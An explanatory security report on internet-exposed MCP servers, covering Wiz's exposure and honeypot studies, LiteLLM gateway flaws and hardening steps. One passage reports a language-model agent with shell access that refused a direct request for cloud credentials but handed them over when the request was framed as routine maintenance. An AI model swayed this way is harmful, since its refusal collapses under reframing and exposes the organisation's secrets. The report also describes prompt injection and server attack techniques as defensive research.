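In a 2025 briefing, Wiz called MCP servers high-value targets because they combine sensitive data, flexible tools and stored credentials. Wiz advised builders to guard against ordinary application flaws, control what each user and agent can do, and keep detailed logs.

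Wiz's main example of an ordinary flaw was injection, in which a program puts a caller's text into a command or query without checking it. SQL injection is one kind. In an MCP server, a model writes that text, and a prompt injection can influence what the model writes. Wiz saw potential injection flaws in example code for MCP servers. Guy Goldenberg, a Wiz software engineer, had found similar ones in November 2024, the protocol's first month, in Anthropic's own servers for PostgreSQL, a database, and Puppeteer, a tool that controls a web browser. Other developers were likely to copy such code.

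The briefing also warned of DNS rebinding attacks on servers that use SSE (server-sent events), an early way of connecting to MCP servers over a network. In DNS rebinding, a website changes the network address behind its own domain name so that a visitor's browser sends requests to a server on the visitor's machine. A website can therefore attack a server that outsiders cannot connect to directly.

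Wiz suggested that a user's permissions through MCP might differ from their normal ones. For instance, a sales manager who can delete customer records in the company's ordinary software might only be able to read them through an agent, so a misled agent couldn't delete them.

### How an open server lends out its access

An MCP server uses its stored credential for every caller it accepts. If a server connected to a company's customer database doesn't check who is calling, a stranger can get the same records as an employee's AI assistant without ever seeing the database password.

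The database's logs look normal because the query is well formed and comes from the usual account on the usual machine. No failed logins or refused requests set off an alert. The server's own log might show an unfamiliar address, but only if someone keeps that log and knows which callers to expect.

Wiz gives three reasons why an open MCP server is easier to exploit than other open interfaces. The server describes its tools to anyone who asks, and one generic client can connect to any server. Some servers also offer a language-model agent with command-line access as a tool, so the model alone determines which requests are carried out. One such agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials but returned them when the researchers described the same action as routine maintenance.

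### The 2026 exposure study

Wiz's July 2026 study found MCP in 80% of cloud environments, and about one in six of those environments exposed at least one server to the internet. Of the exposed servers:

- about 70% gave their full tool list to an anonymous caller
- about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool
- about 10% exposed a sensitive backend, meaning the database or other system behind the server
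- a small number returned temporary cloud credentials.

The last group had tools that fetch a web address for the caller. The researchers pointed these tools at the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that issues credentials to machines inside the cloud. This technique is called server-side request forgery.

Access to sensitive data was the most common problem. One server returned a named person's retirement account balance without requiring a login. Another returned a company's entire record of security flaws in its software, including the file and line of each flaw and which findings staff had dismissed as false alarms.

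Tools that could change or delete records came second. Wiz didn't call any of them, to avoid doing damage, so it found that servers advertised these tools to strangers but didn't confirm that every tool worked. The study doesn't give the number of servers tested or define "sensitive backend", so outsiders can't judge how precise the percentages are.

Anonymous access can also be intentional. A server for public documentation may not need a login, and Wiz considers it sound design to list tools openly but reject unauthorized calls. The 10% figure is therefore a better guide to dangerous exposure than the 70%. Even data that looks sensitive may be fake. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), a scan by a company that maps internet-connected systems, describes a server that seemed to offer a company's production settings and API keys. Censys thought it was most likely a honeypot or a test.

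Independent studies also found many open servers, but the rates they report vary widely. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 7,973 live servers through search engines for internet-connected devices. In a random sample of those without authentication, most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer system that gave anyone access to more than 5,000 records. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned for servers four times in July 2026 and tested 414 of them in depth.

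| Study | Measure | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Listed tools to an anonymous caller | About 70% |
| Wiz | Returned real data to an anonymous caller | About 42% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Had no authentication | 40.55% |
| Padilla | Offered tools without any credential | 23% (106 of 464, in one scan) |
| Padilla | Did not use OAuth | 91.8% (380 of 414) |

The 91.8% figure is the easiest to misread, because a server without OAuth may still require an API key or another token. Padilla also excluded from the tests any server that answered the first message with an authentication error, which removed many of the servers most likely to use OAuth.

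### Five percent or one in six

Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), published three months before the exposure study, gives a much lower rate of internet exposure. It also found MCP servers in 80% of cloud environments, but only 5% of those had a server facing the internet.

Of 1,000 environments, 800 would have MCP. If 5% of those 800 exposed a server, that would be 40 environments, and if one in six did, it would be about 133. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) presents the 5% as a share of all environments, which would raise the lower figure only to 50.

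The dates may explain part of the gap. The April report describes its data as coming from throughout 2025, when the number of exposed servers was growing quickly. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports that its count of servers without basic security controls rose from 492 in July 2025 to 1,467 a few months later. However, if exposure tripled because MCP was spreading, the share of environments with MCP should have risen too, but Wiz gives 80% both times. Wiz may have reused the older adoption figure.

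The methods also differ. The April report relied largely on configuration records and software discovery, while researchers in the later study contacted servers and called their tools. Configuration records could miss a server that a cloud service makes public by default, which Wiz describes as a common cause of exposure. Wiz doesn't explain why the two figures differ, so they are best treated as a range.

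If each exposed environment had one exposed server, and 10% of those servers had a sensitive backend, between 4 and 13 of the 1,000 environments would have a sensitive backend open to strangers.

### What the version numbers show

Wiz reported that nearly all the exposed servers negotiated the original protocol version, from November 2024, which had no authentication. In April 2026, however, Censys found that 89.4% of 12,520 services reported the March 2025 version and 8.3% reported the original.

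The scanners may have caused this difference. Under Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), a server had to reply with the version the client offered if it supported that version. A scanner that offered the original version would therefore record it for every server that still accepted it, including servers that also supported newer versions. A scanner built from the specification's sample message would do this, because the sample offers the original version. At least one server library follows the rule, since the code change *fix(server): Implement MCP protocol negotiation* made it return any known version the client requests.

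Wiz doesn't say which version its scanner offered. Censys's scanner probably offered the March 2025 version, because Censys called that version the latest, although two newer ones existed. If so, the 8.3% is a rough estimate of the share of servers that supported only the original version, and Wiz's "nearly all" is far too high.

The anonymous calls show that a server was open whatever version it used, so this question doesn't affect that finding. It does cast doubt on Wiz's explanation that the servers run software older than the protocol's security features. CraftedSignal's *Unauthenticated MCP Servers Expose Cloud Data and Enable Command Execution* (2026), a security alert based on the study, repeats that explanation and singles out servers on the old version. An organization that responded only by updating its software could still have an open server.

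Later studies should be able to settle the matter. In the July 2026 revision, described in Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), each request includes its protocol version, with no opening negotiation. Servers must provide a list of the versions they support when a client requests it.

### Authorization in the specification

Authorization is still optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says network servers that support authorization "SHOULD" follow the OAuth-based procedure, and that local servers should take credentials from their environment instead. Authorization was already optional in the March 2025 version, so the briefing was wrong to say that the specification "requires an OAuth implementation within each MCP server".

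A server that supports authorization must reject any client that arrives without a token and tell it where to get one. The user logs in with a separate authorization service and approves the access, and the client then sends the resulting token with every request. The server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization service issued it for this server. Without the second check, someone could take a token meant for one server and use it at another. Zhou and colleagues date this requirement to the June 2025 revision.

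Tokens also carry scopes, which define what the holder may do. A server can reject a call that needs a scope the token lacks. Builders can use scopes to follow the briefing's advice on access control, but they still have to decide which scope each tool needs and which users should receive each scope.

The briefing was right that OAuth would be "ripe for security bugs". Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account. The sample wasn't typical, because it included only servers that let new clients register automatically and left out 316 with strict company access controls. The most common flaws, found in 96.6% of the sample, were in automatic registration itself.

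### Gateways and the LiteLLM flaw

The 2025 briefing suggested a gateway, which can check callers for servers that don't check them. It can also record who made each call, when the backend would attribute the call only to the server's stored account. To do this, the gateway needs access to everything behind it, a problem Wiz later called "credential concentration".

Cohen and Shriki (2026) report in *Off Guard* that about a third of cloud environments in Wiz's data contain LiteLLM, an AI model proxy. They found a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, in how LiteLLM checked callers when it served as an MCP gateway.

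LiteLLM accepted both its own keys and OAuth tokens there, and passed the OAuth tokens on to outside services such as GitHub. It treated any token that wasn't a valid LiteLLM key as one for an outside service and let the request through with an empty identity. It never checked that the token was real, so any text worked. An attacker could then use the tools of any MCP server that the organization had made available to all LiteLLM users. LiteLLM's documentation recommended that setting for low-risk systems and gave internal knowledge bases as an example, though these can contain a lot of private company information.

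The specification forbids an MCP server from accepting or passing on tokens issued for anything other than that server. LiteLLM's design appears to conflict with this rule, and the flaw arose because LiteLLM tried to handle tokens issued for itself and tokens issued for other services in one place.

Cohen and Shriki confirmed that attackers could exploit the flaw on hundreds of internet-facing installations. They also found that 9.6% of 3,074 public installations, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no authentication. A second flaw, in LiteLLM's guardrails, made this worse. The briefing had listed guardrails among the reasons to use a gateway. Administrators can write them as Python code, and that code could take full control of the machine, so a stranger could take over an installation that used the default key.

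LiteLLM has fixed both flaws. It did not change a feature that forwards requests to any address an authorized user chooses, because LiteLLM doesn't consider the feature a vulnerability. On a badly protected installation, an attacker can still use it to steal cloud credentials.

### What the honeypots recorded

Wiz ran honeypots that imitated LiteLLM and other AI software, and reported on 90 days of attacks against them. Attackers sent made-up single-character tokens, which Wiz identified as exploitation of CVE-2026-59822. The requests Wiz describes were for a list of AI models, not for MCP tools, so they are better evidence of probing than of tool misuse. However, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

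The honeypots recorded more serious attacks through another flaw, CVE-2026-42271. LiteLLM lets users test the settings for a local MCP server before saving them by running the command in those settings. Attackers submitted a command that installed cryptocurrency-mining software and then replied as a real MCP server would, so the test appeared to succeed. The Amazon Q flaw had a similar cause, since that assistant ran a command from an untrusted configuration file. Wiz warns that any tool that tests a server by starting it has the same weakness if an attacker can reach the test.

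Some attackers also read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, which required detailed knowledge of the software. Wiz doesn't say how many attacks or attackers it saw, so the study shows that these methods are in use but not how common they are.

Earlier honeypots had recorded much less attack activity. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), a commentary on an experiment by the security company GreyNoise, quotes its finding that no MCP-specific attacks appeared. In July 2026, *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) reported that 49 addresses had tried to start an MCP session with one small web host in two weeks, although the host had no MCP server. Interest in the protocol has clearly grown, but GreyNoise's results aren't exactly comparable with Wiz's, because GreyNoise set up plain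 MCP servers, while the attackers Wiz observed were using known flaws in one popular product.

A gateway is still worth considering for an organization with many servers, because otherwise staff have to control and log each one separately. But the gateway needs stronger protection than any single server behind it, and Wiz advises securing every service connected to it as if that service were directly exposed to the internet.

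### Wiz's 2026 advice in working order

The exposure and honeypot studies each end with recommendations. Put together, they give an organization five steps.

1. Take inventory. List every MCP server and gateway, give each an owner, and find out which ones the internet can reach and whether they require a login. This has to be a regular task, because 41.6% of the servers Padilla confirmed in one scan were unreachable three days later. Santander Pelaez suggests searching web server logs for MCP requests as a start.

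2. Require authentication. If a server has to be public, it should demand a credential before running a tool, even if it lists its tools openly. Wiz recommends OAuth where possible. An organization can check the result by making a harmless call from outside its network without a token. Wiz advises treating any AI service that is open to the internet without authentication as already compromised.

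3. Narrow the backend access. Least privilege for the server's stored credential limits the damage if authentication fails, as it did in LiteLLM. Blocking outgoing connections the server doesn't need also makes it harder for an attacker to send data out or download more software.

4. Log prompts and tool calls. For attacks that run commands through an agent, the exposure study calls these logs "the only place an attack leaves any useful trace". That is too strong, because Wiz's own honeypot study recommends watching for unusual processes, such as an AI server that opens a command line. Wiz sells a product for that kind of monitoring. The logs need protection too, since one exposed server returned log entries that contained API keys.

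5. Patch quickly. Wiz found that attackers often begin to use a flaw in open-source AI software as soon as the fix appears in the public code, before the flaw has an official number. An organization that waits for the formal notice or its next maintenance window may be too late, so internet-facing servers and gateways should come first.
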